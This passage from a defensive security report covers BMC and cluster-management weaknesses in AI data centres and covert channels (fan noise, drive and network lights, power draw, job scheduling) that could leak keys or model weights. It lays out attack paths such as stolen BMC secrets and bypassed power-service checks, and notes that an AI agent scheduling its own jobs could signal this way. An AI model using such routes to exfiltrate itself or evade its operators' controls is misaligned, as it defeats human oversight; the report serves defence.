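The BMC's firmware enforces the roles and the lockdown mode, so neither restricts an attacker who controls that firmware. Malicious firmware could set the fans directly despite the lock and still show the operator that the lock is on.

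In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker could bypass the Redfish login without an account or replacement firmware, either over the management network or from the host through the Redfish host interface. Roles and strong passwords gave no protection. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. NVIDIA's examples for the DGX B300 contain AMI's extensions to Redfish, so owners of that system should follow AMI's security advisories as well as NVIDIA's.

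Many newer servers check the BMC's firmware before it runs. The DGX B300, for instance, has separate components called roots of trust for the BMC and for the start-up firmware. A root of trust can reject firmware without a valid signature, but genuine firmware with a flaw like AMI's is validly signed, so it passes the check.

Old firmware versions are a problem for the same reason. The DGX B300 normally installs firmware only if it is newer than the current version, but the Redfish setting ForceUpdate overrides this rule. In DMTF's registry, changing the update settings and installing firmware both require only the ConfigureComponents privilege. Unless NVIDIA has added another check, an Operator account might be enough to reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Whoever runs the server should test whether the BMC accepts a downgrade from such an account.

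### US government advice

In June 2023 the US National Security Agency and CISA published joint advice called *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*. They warned that many organisations neglect BMCs, and that an attacker who controls one can act before the operating system starts and can survive its reinstallation. Their main recommendations are:

- Replace default passwords and give each administrator a separate account.
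- Put BMCs on an isolated network and restrict which machines can connect to them.
- Follow the manufacturer's hardening guide.
- Check regularly for firmware updates.
- Monitor the integrity of the BMC's firmware, and scan it where tools exist.
- Move sensitive work to servers with better firmware protection.

Separate accounts also make the logs more useful, because the operator can see whose password an attacker used to change a power cap.

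In the same month, CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to take any internet-exposed management interface off the internet, or put a separate access control in front of it, within 14 days of discovering it. CISA's examples of such interfaces included iDRAC and iLO. An air-gapped cluster already meets this requirement.

Under the joint advice, organisations should also secure and update BMCs that nobody uses, since someone may connect one later. Root can send commands to the BMC even when no management cable is plugged in, if the server's local link to it is still open.

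## Cluster-management software and the credentials it holds

An AI cluster can have thousands of servers, too many to configure one at a time, so operators manage them with central software. Because this software must be able to change settings on any server, whoever controls it can usually undo the locks on all of them.

Much cluster-management software runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts containers on a group of machines and keeps them running. Kubernetes can also schedule AI jobs, although many clusters use a scheduler called Slurm for that.

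### Root on every server

A cluster operator can often gain host root on a server without breaking into it. A Kubernetes DaemonSet runs one copy of a container on every machine. Operators use DaemonSets for monitoring agents and GPU drivers, and some of these containers are privileged. Anyone who can create a privileged DaemonSet can use a single request to get nearly full control of every host, including its fan files, power files and IPMI device. Slurm administrators have similar power because they can set a script that normally runs as root on each machine before a job starts.

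Kubernetes has a built-in check that can refuse privileged containers. It works by namespace, a named division of the cluster with its own permissions. An operator can apply the check to the namespaces that run AI jobs and exempt a namespace for trusted services. This stops ordinary users from starting privileged containers, but a Kubernetes administrator can remove the check or start one in the exempt namespace.

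The operator can also replace a server's operating system. NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo) is open-source software that prepares servers and hands them over to users. NVIDIA's *Redfish Workflow* describes how NICo restarts machines through their BMCs and boots them from the network. It can install almost any operating system this way, including one without kernel lockdown or with the fan drivers restored. Secure Boot can block an unsigned image, but the same management software often controls the firmware settings.

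| Lock on a server | How a cluster operator may get past it |
|---|---|
| File permissions and container restrictions | Start a privileged container |
| SELinux or AppArmor, missing drivers, kernel lockdown | Install a different operating system |
| Intel's lock bit, set by firmware | Change the firmware setting and restart |
| Closed KCS link | Reopen it with a stored BMC password |
| BMC lockdown mode | Turn it off with a stored BMC password |
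| BMC ceiling on GPU power | Raise it through the power-management software |

Reinstalling a server stops its jobs, so staff would probably notice if it happened across a busy cluster. The same is true of switching off whole racks, which NICo can also do, according to NVIDIA's *Rack Level Administration RLA*. Changes to power limits are much harder to notice because they are routine and the jobs keep running.

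### NVIDIA's Domain Power Service

NVIDIA's Domain Power Service (DPS) monitors power use across a data centre and sets power limits to keep the machines within the available supply. NVIDIA now calls it Dynamic Power Software and offers it as a developer preview, which customers shouldn't use in production except in an authorized collaboration. It can also be installed in air-gapped clusters.

DPS sets limits over Redfish, and what it can set depends on the server. The ranges below come from NVIDIA's examples.

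| Server | What DPS can limit | Example range |
|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 and H200 | The whole server, with separate limits for GPUs, CPUs and memory | 2,500 to 10,200 W per server |
| DGX B200 | Each GPU and CPU | 200 to 1,000 W per GPU |
| DGX GB200 | Each GPU, CPU and processor module | 1,500 to 3,000 W per module |

A GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with two modules each. Raising every module from its lowest power limit to its highest raises the rack's total limit by 54 kilowatts, but the rack's actual draw rises that much only if its chips are busy enough.

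DPS needs a BMC login for every server it manages. NVIDIA's *Credentials and Secrets Configuration* lists three places to store the passwords: Kubernetes secrets (the default), files, or BCM, NVIDIA's own cluster manager. It also mentions a dedicated password vault but marks it as not implemented.

A Kubernetes secret is a small record for passwords and keys. Kubernetes encodes the contents in base64, which anyone can reverse without a key, and by default it doesn't encrypt them in its database. Their protection depends almost entirely on the rules about who may read the record. In the example in NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, each BMC has its own secret, all the secrets are in one namespace, and each contains the password of an account called "admin".

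### What a stolen secret gives an attacker

Suppose an attacker can read these secrets and the "admin" accounts have the Redfish Administrator role.

1. **The attacker gets the passwords.** Kubernetes permissions often cover every secret in a namespace, so someone who can read one server's password can usually read them all. Permission to start containers in that namespace is enough too, because a container can load the secrets as files.
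2. **The attacker needs a route to the BMCs.** The DPS server has one, and other containers in the same cluster may have one unless network rules block them. Someone with root on a server may also be able to use that server's password locally, through the Redfish host interface.
3. **The attacker logs in with all the account's rights.** DPS only has to read power data and set limits and profiles, but the account can also change fan settings and switch on lights.
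4. **The attacker avoids DPS's own checks.** On the H100 and H200, for example, DPS checks that a new cap doesn't exceed what the power supplies can safely deliver. A request sent straight to the BMC skips that check and wouldn't appear in DPS's logs.
5. **The attacker can undo other locks.** Administrator rights on the BMC are enough to reopen KCS, turn off lockdown mode or change what the server boots.
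6. **The attacker can stay.** They can create another BMC account, which still works after the operator changes the stolen password.

If the passwords stay in BCM instead, DPS holds a login to BCM, which in NVIDIA's example is the root account. An attacker who stole that login could fetch the BMC passwords and might be able to do much more, so an operator should create a narrower account for DPS if BCM allows it.

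An attacker may not need the BMC passwords to change power caps. NVIDIA's command list shows that the DPS command-line tool has commands for power and GPU policies, so a sufficiently privileged DPS login is enough. The quick-start installation, which NVIDIA intends only for evaluation, accepts any user name and password. In production, DPS can check logins against an organisation's user directory, but NVIDIA's example settings make "admin" the default role. An operator who copied them might make everyone in the directory a DPS administrator.

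To limit the damage, an operator can give DPS its own account on each BMC, with a different password on each and the narrowest role that can set power limits. Under the standard Redfish privileges, that role would also allow control of the fans. DPS should also run in a separate Kubernetes cluster from the AI jobs, so that a job that escapes its container doesn't land on a machine that holds the secrets.

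### NICo's distrust of the server

NVIDIA says NICo is designed to treat the machine as untrustworthy. Operators use it to rent whole servers to customers who may have root on them, and a customer could tamper with a server before the next customer gets it. NICo wipes machines between customers, checks their firmware and manages their BMC passwords.

NICo also restricts the host's access to the BMC. NVIDIA's *FAQs* say it does this where the server supports it, for example by using Dell's iDRAC lockdown or disabling KCS. The protection therefore varies by server model, and iDRAC9's lockdown still allows changes to the power cap and the identify light.

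In NICo's usual design, BMCs have their own management network. NICo also lets the BMC and the host's operating system share a network on servers that have no data processing unit (DPU), such as a BlueField card, or that use it as an ordinary network card. NVIDIA warns that the shared design doesn't separate the BMC from the host by itself, so the operator has to add access rules or private subnetworks in the switches. Without them, root on one server could try to log in to its neighbours' BMCs.

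Customers don't need a BMC password to use a server's text console. They connect to a NICo service, which checks that the server is currently assigned to them and then opens the console.

These measures protect the BMCs from the people using the servers, but they make NICo a more valuable target. After NICo takes in new servers, it applies one site-wide credential to all the host BMCs, according to NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup*. Anyone who stole that credential and could reach the management network could log in to all of them. According to NVIDIA, version 2.1 can change a machine's BMC password while no customer is using the machine, which shortens the time a stolen password is useful.

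Before version 0.7.0, NICo's web interface used a login written into its code if the operator hadn't set up single sign-on. NVIDIA's *NICo Debug Web UI* records that the company removed this login as a top-priority vulnerability. Lab installations then had no login by default until version 2.1, so operators of older versions should check how their interface is protected.

### The debate over a Redfish proxy

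DPS wouldn't need BMC passwords if it sent its requests through NICo, which could check each one and forward it with a password that DPS never receives. A developer proposed such a proxy on 1 April 2026 (spydaNVIDIA, *feat*, 2026), and NICo's developers spent the next week arguing about how it should restrict requests.

In the first version, the power service identified itself with a certificate and could read anything from the BMCs. It could change settings only through addresses listed in NICo's configuration file. The example list let it turn GPU power profiles on and off, and create and update power budgets. spydaNVIDIA wanted the list so that the power service wouldn't have administrator access to every BMC.

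Another developer, poroh, objected that the restriction was set only in configuration, not enforced in NICo's code. Whoever set up a cluster could add any address to the list, including one that restarts servers. Poroh compared this to giving outsiders direct access to a database with a text filter in front. The objection was mainly about reliability, since NICo tracks each machine's state and an unexpected restart could make its records wrong. It also applies to security, because an attacker who can edit the configuration file can add addresses to the list.

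A third developer, zhaozhongn, replied that operators already have to get many other settings right, and that they can change open-source code as easily as configuration. The second point is less convincing for a cluster that runs only signed software, because changing the code means building and signing a new version, while changing the list might take one edit by one person.

poroh suggested replacing the proxy with a few fixed operations, such as updating a power budget or switching a workload profile. A developer called kensimon agreed that the software shouldn't depend so heavily on a carefully written list. On 7 April spydaNVIDIA moved the permitted requests into the code, but poroh still wasn't satisfied, because they were BMC addresses for particular NVIDIA models. poroh wanted NICo to offer general operations for reading power sensors and setting CPU and GPU limits. zhaozhongn answered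 that NICo couldn't understand the power controls of every present and future model, and dismissed poroh's review on 8 April.

NVIDIA has since shipped a BMC proxy. Version 2.1 includes it in NICo's main installation package, with default settings for power operations through DPS. Version 2.2, current as of late October 2026, added an optional way to manage power through DPS, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The notes for version 2.1 don't explain how the proxy restricts requests. An operator can test the proxy by using the power service's certificate to send a request that should fail, such as setting a fan to its current value.

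The April proposal exempted administrators from the list. NICo's role rules already determined who could use the proxy, and anyone they admitted could send any request to any BMC. This is convenient for repairs, but the list doesn't protect against a cluster operator with an administrator's certificate. The proxy still helps somewhat because the operator doesn't need to know the BMC passwords, so the organisation can revoke the certificate and log every request in one place. NVIDIA's notes mention that version 2.0 also has a flag that lets power and firmware commands bypass the component that tracks each machine's state. Using this flag should trigger an alert.

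Neither a list of permitted addresses nor a set of fixed operations would stop a compromised power service from signalling through the power caps it is allowed to set. The service could send a permitted address any wattage in the allowed range, at any rate. Signalling would be easier to limit with fixed operations, because developers could build a minimum interval between changes and a short list of wattages into the one operation that sets GPU limits. To enforce the same limits, a general proxy would have to interpret a different message format for each type of server.

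OpenStack, the open-source cloud software, has a design for a narrower proxy, *Redfish Proxy for Ironic Node Power Controls*, which gives people who rent a server basic power controls without a BMC password. They receive a temporary token tied to their account, and the proxy revokes it when they end the session. Such a proxy doesn't need to forward requests for fan speeds or power caps, but its users can still turn a server off and on.

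### Scheduling as indirect control

A cluster operator without BMC access or root can still indirectly control the heat and power of many racks at once by starting, stopping and placing jobs. An AI agent that schedules its own experiments can do the same.

An attacker who controls the jobs on 100 racks can make each rack busy or idle. If a receiver can tell the racks apart, each pattern carries up to 100 bits. A receiver who can measure only the total power sees how many racks are busy, a number from 0 to 100, so each pattern carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. If the measurement distinguishes only four levels, each pattern carries 2 bits.

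| What the receiver can distinguish | Changes needed for a 256-bit key | One change every 10 minutes | One change every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 100 racks | 3 | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| The exact number of busy racks | 39 | 6.5 hours | 39 hours |
| Four levels of total power | 128 | 21 hours | 5.3 days |

Other people's jobs also change the total, so real transfers would take longer.

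Random placement helps against a receiver who can tell the racks apart, because the attacker no longer chooses which ones are busy. NICo's REST interface picks a random server of the requested type by default, but its lower-level interface requires the caller to name the machine, and version 2.1 can also let customers choose one through the REST interface. Random placement can slow AI training by putting jobs on machines without fast connections to each other. It also doesn't hide the total power, because the same number of racks is busy wherever the jobs run.

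An operator can slow the signal by requiring a minimum time between one user's large jobs, or by adding a random delay before each job starts. Both would annoy researchers who need to restart crashed jobs quickly. A limit that applies only after several starts in a day would affect fewer of them.

### Separate duties and second approvals

Separating duties is the most practical of the organisational defences because existing products support it. NICo manages the machines but doesn't build the Slurm or Kubernetes clusters that run on them, so people who schedule jobs don't need NICo accounts. Kubernetes permissions can also deny them access to the DPS secrets. The operator should give the logs to someone who controls neither the jobs nor the power caps. The separation fails if one administrator account can change everybody's permissions, and small teams commonly have such an account.

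Two-person approval usually takes extra work. In NICo, a single user with the right administrator role can set the root credential for one BMC or for the whole site, according to NVIDIA's *Create Or Update BMC Credential*. To add a second approver, an operator can keep the cluster's configuration in version-control software such as GitLab, which can require a colleague to approve each change before an automatic service applies it. This can cover privileged DaemonSets, the proxy's list and the power policies, but only if people can't log in and change them directly.

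Some password vaults can withhold a password until a second person approves its release. This works for a rarely used administrator account, but not for DPS, which has to log in to BMCs at any hour without waiting for approval.

Approval can also be too slow in an emergency. If a cooling system fails, one person should be able to lower the power caps immediately. An operator could allow this but require two people to raise the caps again. An attacker who wanted to lower and raise a cap repeatedly would then need a second person's approval for every increase. The emergency command should lower all servers to the same cap, so that the choice of servers can't carry data.

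Limits on how often a cap may change are the hardest of these measures to find ready-made. DPS can automatically correct excessive power use, but this feature is off by default. Its example settings include a 10-second interval and a maximum of ten attempts, which don't restrict how often a user may change a policy. DPS 0.8.3 also changes caps faster than before because it sends new limits to several GPUs in parallel, according to NVIDIA's *0.8.x Release Notes*. NICo 2.1 can apply site-wide changes such as firmware updates in phases, with a limit on the share of racks in each phase, but an operator would have to build a similar limit for power caps. The proxy is a good place for that limit if the power service has no other route to the BMCs.

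Such a restriction should also cover customers. In *feat*, zhaozhongn outlined a plan to let NICo's users choose a named power profile when they rent a server and change it later. If NVIDIA builds this, a customer without administrator rights over the cluster could change a server's power limit with a direct command.

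## What still moves fans and lights when the commands are blocked

An operator can block every command that sets a fan speed or a light, but the fans will still speed up when the chips get hot, and some lights will still blink when data moves. The best-known fan experiment used those commands, so its results provide a baseline for judging what remains possible without them.

### Fansmitter

Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Fansmitter*, sent data from a Dell desktop computer without loudspeakers to a phone in the same room. Their program ran a cooling fan at one speed for a 0 and another for a 1, and the phone's microphone picked up the difference. A fan's main tone depends on how often its blades pass a fixed point:

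```
tone in hertz = number of blades x revolutions per minute / 60
```

A typical case fan with seven blades produces a tone of about 117 hertz at 1,000 revolutions per minute. Its noise increases roughly with the fifth power of its speed.

| Distance to phone | Fan speeds (revolutions per minute) | Bits per minute | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1,000 and 1,600 | 3 | 85 minutes |
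| 1 metre | 4,000 and 4,250 | 15 | 17 minutes |
| 4 metres | 2,000 and 2,500 | 10 | 26 minutes |
| 8 metres | 4,100 and 4,500 | 10 | 26 minutes |

At the best rate, 15 bits a minute (900 an hour), sending a terabyte of model weights would take about a million years. Sending the key would take about 23 minutes at best, which is longer than the table shows because only 12 of every 16 bits in the transmission format carried data.

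The published results show one alternating eight-bit pattern for each setting and give no error rate. They are good evidence that a phone can tell two fan speeds apart, but weaker evidence that it could receive a whole key without mistakes.

Guri and colleagues suggest several countermeasures and give a drawback for each:

- Keeping phones and other microphones away from sensitive computers takes space.
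- Security software can watch or block access to the fan controls, but malware with deep access to the system can evade it.
- A driver can regulate the fan speed itself, with the same weakness.
- Noise detectors give false alarms.
- Playing background noise would bother people in a quiet office.
- Quieter fans, insulated cases and water cooling are expensive, and quieter fans still make some noise.

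The objection to software applies to defences on the infected computer, not to a BMC that refuses fan commands from the host.

A later experiment used vibration instead of sound. In *AiR-ViBeR*, Guri (2020) placed a phone on the same table as a desktop computer and read the fan speed with the phone's motion sensor. At distances up to about 1.6 metres, this carried half a bit per second, enough to send a key in eight and a half minutes. However, a Raspberry Pi, a small separate computer, controlled the fan through a wire to the fan's control pin. The experiment therefore tested the vibrations and the receiver, not whether malware could control the fan that well through the computer's own software.

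### Listening in a server hall

The Fansmitter test room was a computer lab with seven workstations, a few network switches and air conditioning. A server hall has far more fans, and its operator can ban phones.

For *Why Some Like It Loud* (2018), Islam, Yang and colleagues recorded a rack of 20 Dell servers in a university data centre. At first the air conditioners drowned out almost every change in the servers' fan noise. Most of the air-conditioner noise was low-pitched, so the researchers filtered out everything below 200 hertz. The remaining noise followed the servers' power use. The same filter would remove Fansmitter's lowest tones, at about 145 and 170 hertz, but keep the tones near 500 hertz that gave its highest data rate.

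Noise still rose much less with power in the data centre than in the quiet lab. In the lab, the researchers found that the noise energy of four servers rose with about the 6.8th power of electrical power. By that formula, raising their total power from 560 to 800 watts would make the noise energy about 11 times as great. In the data centre, the same increase per server, from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts across 20 servers, raised the filtered noise energy by a factor of only about 1.7.

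Each Dell server also had seven fans and controlled them separately according to the temperature of different zones. The fans produced different tones, so the recordings had no single prominent tone for a receiver to follow. An attacker who can only run workloads can't set all seven fans to the same speed, as one with direct control could.

Distance limits reception too. Islam and colleagues give the useful range as a few metres in one place and ten metres or more in another. Their listener was a customer with microphones on its own racks in a shared data centre, so banning phones wouldn't have stopped it. An AI company that rents part of a building should consider who owns the racks nearby.

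A cluster operator can make the signal louder by changing the workload on many servers at once. Noise energy from separate servers adds up, so 20 similar servers working in step change the total by about 20 times as much as one does. This makes the signal easier to detect from a distance, but it doesn't make the fans respond any faster.

### From workload to fan speed

With the fan commands blocked, the BMC normally keeps adjusting the fans to the temperature. An ordinary job can use this automatic control without asking for any special rights:

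1. The job starts a heavy calculation, and the chips draw more power almost immediately.
2. The chips warm up, followed by the metal heat sinks attached to them.
3. Temperature sensors report the change to the BMC.
4. The BMC chooses a higher fan speed, and the fans accelerate.
5. The extra air cools the chips until the temperature settles.

When the job stops, the same steps happen in reverse.

The second step is slow because metal has to absorb heat before it gets warmer:

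```
heat capacity x rate of warming = power in - heat carried away
```

For example, a half-kilogram copper heat sink absorbs about 190 joules for each degree it warms. An extra 100 watts warms it by about half a degree per second at first, so a ten-degree rise takes at least 20 seconds. A small chip warms much faster than its heat sink, so the delay also depends on where the sensor is.

Fan controllers usually add a delay of their own. They may average several readings, ignore small changes, or wait before slowing the fans down, so the fans don't constantly speed up and slow down. If an attacker switches the workload too quickly, the fans stay at a nearly steady speed between low and high.

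Islam and colleagues measured this loop on their four Dell servers in the lab. When the total power jumped from 230 to 845 watts, the fans took about 60 seconds to respond, then ran faster than necessary before gradually settling. The fans on a set of Supermicro servers instead sped up moderately at first, and went faster only if the power stayed high.

The researchers expected shorter delays in practice because server power usually changes by less. But they explained that a larger change heats the server faster, which suggests a smaller one could take longer to trigger the fans. Neither effect gives a reliable estimate of the delay on a modern AI server, which has far more powerful chips and larger heat sinks.

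### Estimating the rate without fan commands

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that sent data through a server's fans by changing only the workload. Islam and colleagues came closest, but they eavesdropped on normal work to find out when other customers were using a lot of power, so that an attacker could overload the shared supply at those times.

With four microphones, their method caught 54 percent of these moments, and 48 percent of its alarms were correct. These moments made up only about 7 percent of the time, so random alarms would have been correct far less often. Loudspeakers playing recorded server noise stood in for two of the three customers in the test. A deliberate sender could do better, because it could choose long, strong changes and repeat them.

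The data rate depends on how quickly the fans can change from one recognisable speed to another and back, which nobody seems to have measured for this purpose. The 60-second delay doesn't set the rate by itself, because a constant delay would only make the message arrive a minute late. The following figures are estimates that assume two fan speeds and no errors.

| Time needed for each bit | Time for a 256-bit key |
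|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 8 hours 32 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 21 hours 20 minutes |

Two minutes per bit is a reasonable middle estimate for a server like the Dells, with about a minute for the fans to respond and another for their speed to settle. That is 30 bits an hour, a thirtieth of Fansmitter's best rate. Blocking the fan commands would then lengthen a 17-minute transfer to more than eight hours, though both rates are too slow for copying out model weights.

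A receiver that could distinguish more than two levels would speed this up. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) uses a neural network to sort sound recordings from a server room into four levels of power use. If a receiver could reliably distinguish four levels in a deliberate signal, each level would carry two bits and the estimated times would halve.

BitWhisper, an earlier experiment, sent data between two neighbouring computers as heat. *LED-it-GO* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2017) lists its rate as 1 to 8 bits an hour over 40 centimetres, so a key would take between 32 hours and more than ten days. The fan loop should be faster, because heat from a server's own chips doesn't have to travel through the air to a second computer before it affects the fans.

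An operator can replace these estimates with measurements by alternating heavy and light loads on a test server and recording the fan speeds through the BMC. The shortest interval at which fan speeds still change with the load gives a rough limit on how quickly the load can change fan speeds on that server model. The test is worth repeating after a BMC update, because new firmware can change how the fans respond.

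### Making the fans harder to use

A server that removes more heat at the same temperature has to move more air, so any automatic fan controller must respond to the workload to some extent. Running the fans at full speed all the time would stop fan speed from depending on the workload, but Islam and colleagues reject this because it wastes a huge amount of energy.

Random changes in fan speed are cheaper. When Guri added them in the vibration experiment, more than 30 percent of the received bits were wrong. That is a severe error rate, but it doesn't close the channel. With 30 percent of bits flipped at random, error correction can in theory still recover about 0.12 bits of information from each bit sent:

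```
1 + 0.3 x log2(0.3) + 0.7 x log2(0.7) = 0.12
```

At half a bit per second, sending the key would take at least 72 minutes instead of eight and a half. Guri also warned that malware deep in the operating system could disable the program that makes the changes. Putting this function in the BMC's firmware would avoid that problem, and the BMC could limit the added changes to increases in fan speed so that the chips always got enough air.

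The BMC could also raise the fan speed immediately but wait an hour before lowering it. An attacker could then cause at most one rise an hour, but could still send data through the timing of each rise. A receiver that could tell which of 60 possible minutes the rise happened in would learn almost six bits. At that rate, sending the key would take nearly three days, by a rough estimate. Few manufacturers are likely to offer this setting, so it is mainly an option for operators that build their own BMC firmware.

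None of this necessarily covers the fans inside the power supplies. According to Guri and colleagues, an internal controller runs these fans in desktop computers, and software usually can't set their speed. If they respond to the power supply's own temperature, a heavy workload still speeds them up.

### Liquid cooling

Liquid cooling removes much of the signal because pumped liquid carries heat away from the hottest chips, so they don't need a fan next to them. The Fansmitter and AiR-ViBeR papers both recommend water cooling to prevent fan signals but describe it as too expensive for wide use. That was a fair judgement for office computers, but large AI clusters increasingly use liquid cooling anyway because their densest racks are hard to cool with air.

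A liquid-cooled server may still have fans for its memory, drives and network cards, and its power supplies may have their own. These parts also work harder during some jobs, but they produce much less heat than the GPUs, so their fans should give a weaker signal.

The pumps can also respond to the workload. A cooling unit may change its pump speed or open a valve when the returning liquid gets warmer, and fans elsewhere in the building eventually have to remove the same heat. These changes should be slower and harder to trace to one server, because many servers share the liquid. For example, warming 100 litres of water by one degree takes about 420 kilojoules, which an extra 10 kilowatts would supply in about 42 seconds.

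A cluster operator who controls every server on a cooling loop can still change the total load on it, so the defender should check how the pumps respond to a changing load as well as who can send them commands. For a single ordinary job, liquid cooling probably limits fan signals more than any lock on the fan controls.

### Status lights and activity lights

A lock can freeze status lights, such as the identify light on the front of a server, that change only when software or firmware commands them to. But an activity light blinks when a drive or network port handles data, so any program that moves data can still affect it.

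| Light | What changes it | What a lock can do |
|---|---|---|
| Server identify light | A command or a button | Freeze it against software |
| Drive locate light | A command | Freeze it |
| Drive activity light | Reading from or writing to the drive | Nothing while the drive is in use |
| Network activity light | Traffic, and on many cards also a command | Block only the command |
| Network link light | Connecting, disconnecting or changing speed, and on many cards also a command | Block the commands, but not a real change in the connection |

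A light's normal purpose doesn't determine whether a lock on commands can stop software from blinking it. *Exfiltration of Data from Air-gapped Networks via Unmodulated LED Status Indicators* (2017) puts the lights from two experiments, LED-it-GO and xLED, in the same class. A lock could have stopped xLED, which switched lights on and off with commands, but not LED-it-GO, which made a light blink by reading from a disk.

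### LED-it-GO: the drive light

In the LED-it-GO experiment, Guri and colleagues sent data using the drive activity light on three desktop computers. They found no reliable general command for turning this light on, so their program read from the drive to send a 1 and paused to send a 0. Reading 60 megabytes kept the light on for about 630 milliseconds, while reading 4 kilobytes or less lit it for 0.18 milliseconds.

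The receiver determined the data rate. An ordinary webcam or security camera could receive 15 bits per second, and a fast action camera 100 to 120. A light sensor, which takes many more readings per second than a camera, could receive up to 4,000.

| Receiver | Rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam or security camera | 15 bits per second | 17 seconds | 16,900 years |
| Fast action camera | 120 bits per second | 2 seconds | 2,100 years |
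| Light sensor | 4,000 bits per second | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |

All these receivers need a view of the light. At night, the researchers could see the signal from 20 metres away outside the building. At the highest speeds a person can't see the flicker, and at lower speeds it looks like normal disk activity.

According to the paper, ordinary user rights are enough, but the researchers' program read the raw disk and cleared the kernel's disk cache, both of which normally require root. They did this because Linux keeps recently used data in memory, and a read from memory doesn't light the drive's LED. An ordinary job that can use a local drive can still make the light blink, but caching and other programs' disk activity would probably make the timing less exact.

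Server drive lights may also behave differently from those on the desktops in the experiment. Some blink at a fixed rate for as long as the drive is busy, which would hide the quick changes that the light sensor relied on. An attacker could then signal only by making the drive busy or idle for longer periods. Even at one bit per second, sending the key would take a little over four minutes.

Of the outputs discussed so far, drive lights come closest to being fast enough to leak model weights. Sixty-four lights sending 4,000 bits per second each could leak a terabyte in a year. The attacker would need a separate sensor focused on each light and a year without interruption, which is far-fetched in a guarded hall. With ordinary cameras, which read 15 bits per second from each light, leaking a terabyte in a year would take about 17,000 lights.

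### xLED: routers and switches

Servers connect to switches and routers, which have their own long rows of lights. In *xLED*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) put their program on three home Wi-Fi routers and used commands to turn the lights on and off. The program could run as part of malicious firmware, or as a script that an infected computer on the network started after logging in to the router.

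One light sent more than 1,000 bits per second to a light sensor. In one test, a router sent 32 bits at about 3,500 bits per second with under 5 percent errors. The researchers also varied how many of seven lights were on. They could distinguish eight brightness levels at a rate equal to 10,000 bits per second. Most cameras received 15 bits per second from each light, or 120 from eight lights together.

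The researchers acknowledged that Wi-Fi routers aren't typical of air-gapped networks and said they wanted to test the lights rather than the routers. A data-centre switch may control its lights differently, so the rates may not apply to it.

To repeat this, an attacker needs control of the switch, not the server. Restrictions on a server's operating system or BMC don't affect the switch's lights, so the operator has to protect the switch separately, with signed firmware where the manufacturer offers it and a management login that the servers can't reach.

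A server can still affect a switch's lights without logging in to it, by sending traffic through one of its ports. Guri and colleagues cite research from 2002 showing that lights on some communication equipment followed the data passing through it. They didn't measure how fast a server could signal this way. If a job could make a port visibly busy or idle once a second, sending a key would again take a little over four minutes. However, constant traffic from other jobs could keep the light blinking throughout.

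### ETHERLED: network cards

Guri (2022), in *ETHERLED*, turned to the lights on a computer's own network port and compared three ways of controlling them.

| Method | Highest rate | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change the speed of the connection, which changes the light's colour | 1 bit per second | Root |
| Turn the port off and on, or use its identify function | 2 bits per second | Network administration rights on Linux |
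| Control the lights from the driver or the card's firmware | 100 bits per second | Kernel access or control of the firmware |

Sending a 256-bit key through the lights takes about two to four minutes with the slower methods and a few seconds through the driver or firmware. A phone or a good security camera could read the lights from 30 metres, and a telescope could do so from more than 100 metres.

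All three methods are direct control, so an ordinary container without network administration rights shouldn't be able to use them. Stopping root is harder because the server needs its network driver. Signed drivers, kernel lockdown and a network card that rejects firmware changes from the host should block the fastest method, but root can normally still turn a port off and on.

Sending a key by changing the connection's speed or turning the port off would be easy to notice on an AI cluster. It could interrupt the network a hundred times or more, which would probably crash a training job and fill the switch's log. Guri suggests that the switch watch for frequent speed changes. The switch is a better place for the alarm than the server, where malware in the kernel could suppress it. The identify function leaves fewer traces in the switch, so it needs its own restriction on the server.

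### Cameras in the hall

A camera's frame rate limits how much it can receive from one light:

```
bits per second = frames per second / frames needed for each bit
```

LED-it-GO needed two frames for each bit, so a camera recording 30 frames per second could receive 15 bits per second. ETHERLED needed three frames for each bit, which would give 10 bits per second with the same camera.

The most convenient camera for an attacker may be one the operator installed. Security cameras often watch server aisles all day and may be on a different network from the air-gapped cluster. Guri notes that in 2021 hackers gained access to about 150,000 security cameras through one company. Pointing the cameras at doors and people instead of equipment panels reduces the risk. Recording fewer frames also helps, but at one frame per second a camera could still capture a key from a single light in about eight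 and a half minutes.

Using a camera to look for suspicious blinking has the same problem, since the camera is another possible receiver. It would also raise many false alarms, because activity lights blink all the time.

### Covering, disconnecting and reprogramming lights

Covering the lights is the simplest remedy, and all three LED papers recommend it. Black tape costs almost nothing and works even if the attacker controls the firmware. The operator should check the covered light with a camera in a dark room, because some tape only dims it.

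Guri considers covers less practical because people need the lights. Technicians in a data centre mostly need them when standing at the rack, so a solid rack door or a hinged cover would hide the lights the rest of the time. But many rack doors have to let cooling air through, so a solid one may not suit an air-cooled server. A small cover over each group of lights avoids this problem.

Disconnecting a light is more permanent. On a desktop computer, the drive light often has its own cable that anyone can unplug. Server lights are more likely to be part of a circuit board or drive bay, so removing one may mean modifying the hardware and losing the warranty. An operator buying thousands of servers could ask the manufacturer to leave out lights that nobody needs.

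A third option is to change the device's firmware settings. Guri describes reprogramming a network card's stored settings so that its lights keep one colour and blinking pattern. This can stop traffic from changing the lights, which blocking commands can't do. But an attacker who can rewrite the settings can restore the old behaviour, so the card also has to reject changes from the host.

Window film and windowless rooms block the view from cameras in other buildings and on drones, but not from a camera inside the hall. Random disk reads or random blinking make a signal harder to decode, but the reads take disk capacity from real work. For drive lights, a cover is cheaper and more reliable than either.

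Technicians can also find a broken part without the lights. The BMC can report which drive has failed, and a label on the bay can show its number. An operator should test this procedure before covering the lights, since pulling the wrong drive could destroy data.

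## What power draw still shows when the power cap is locked

A locked power cap limits a GPU's draw but doesn't hold it steady, so an ordinary job can still change the draw by working or idling. Power draw also responds to work far faster than fan speed does.

### The swing under a cap

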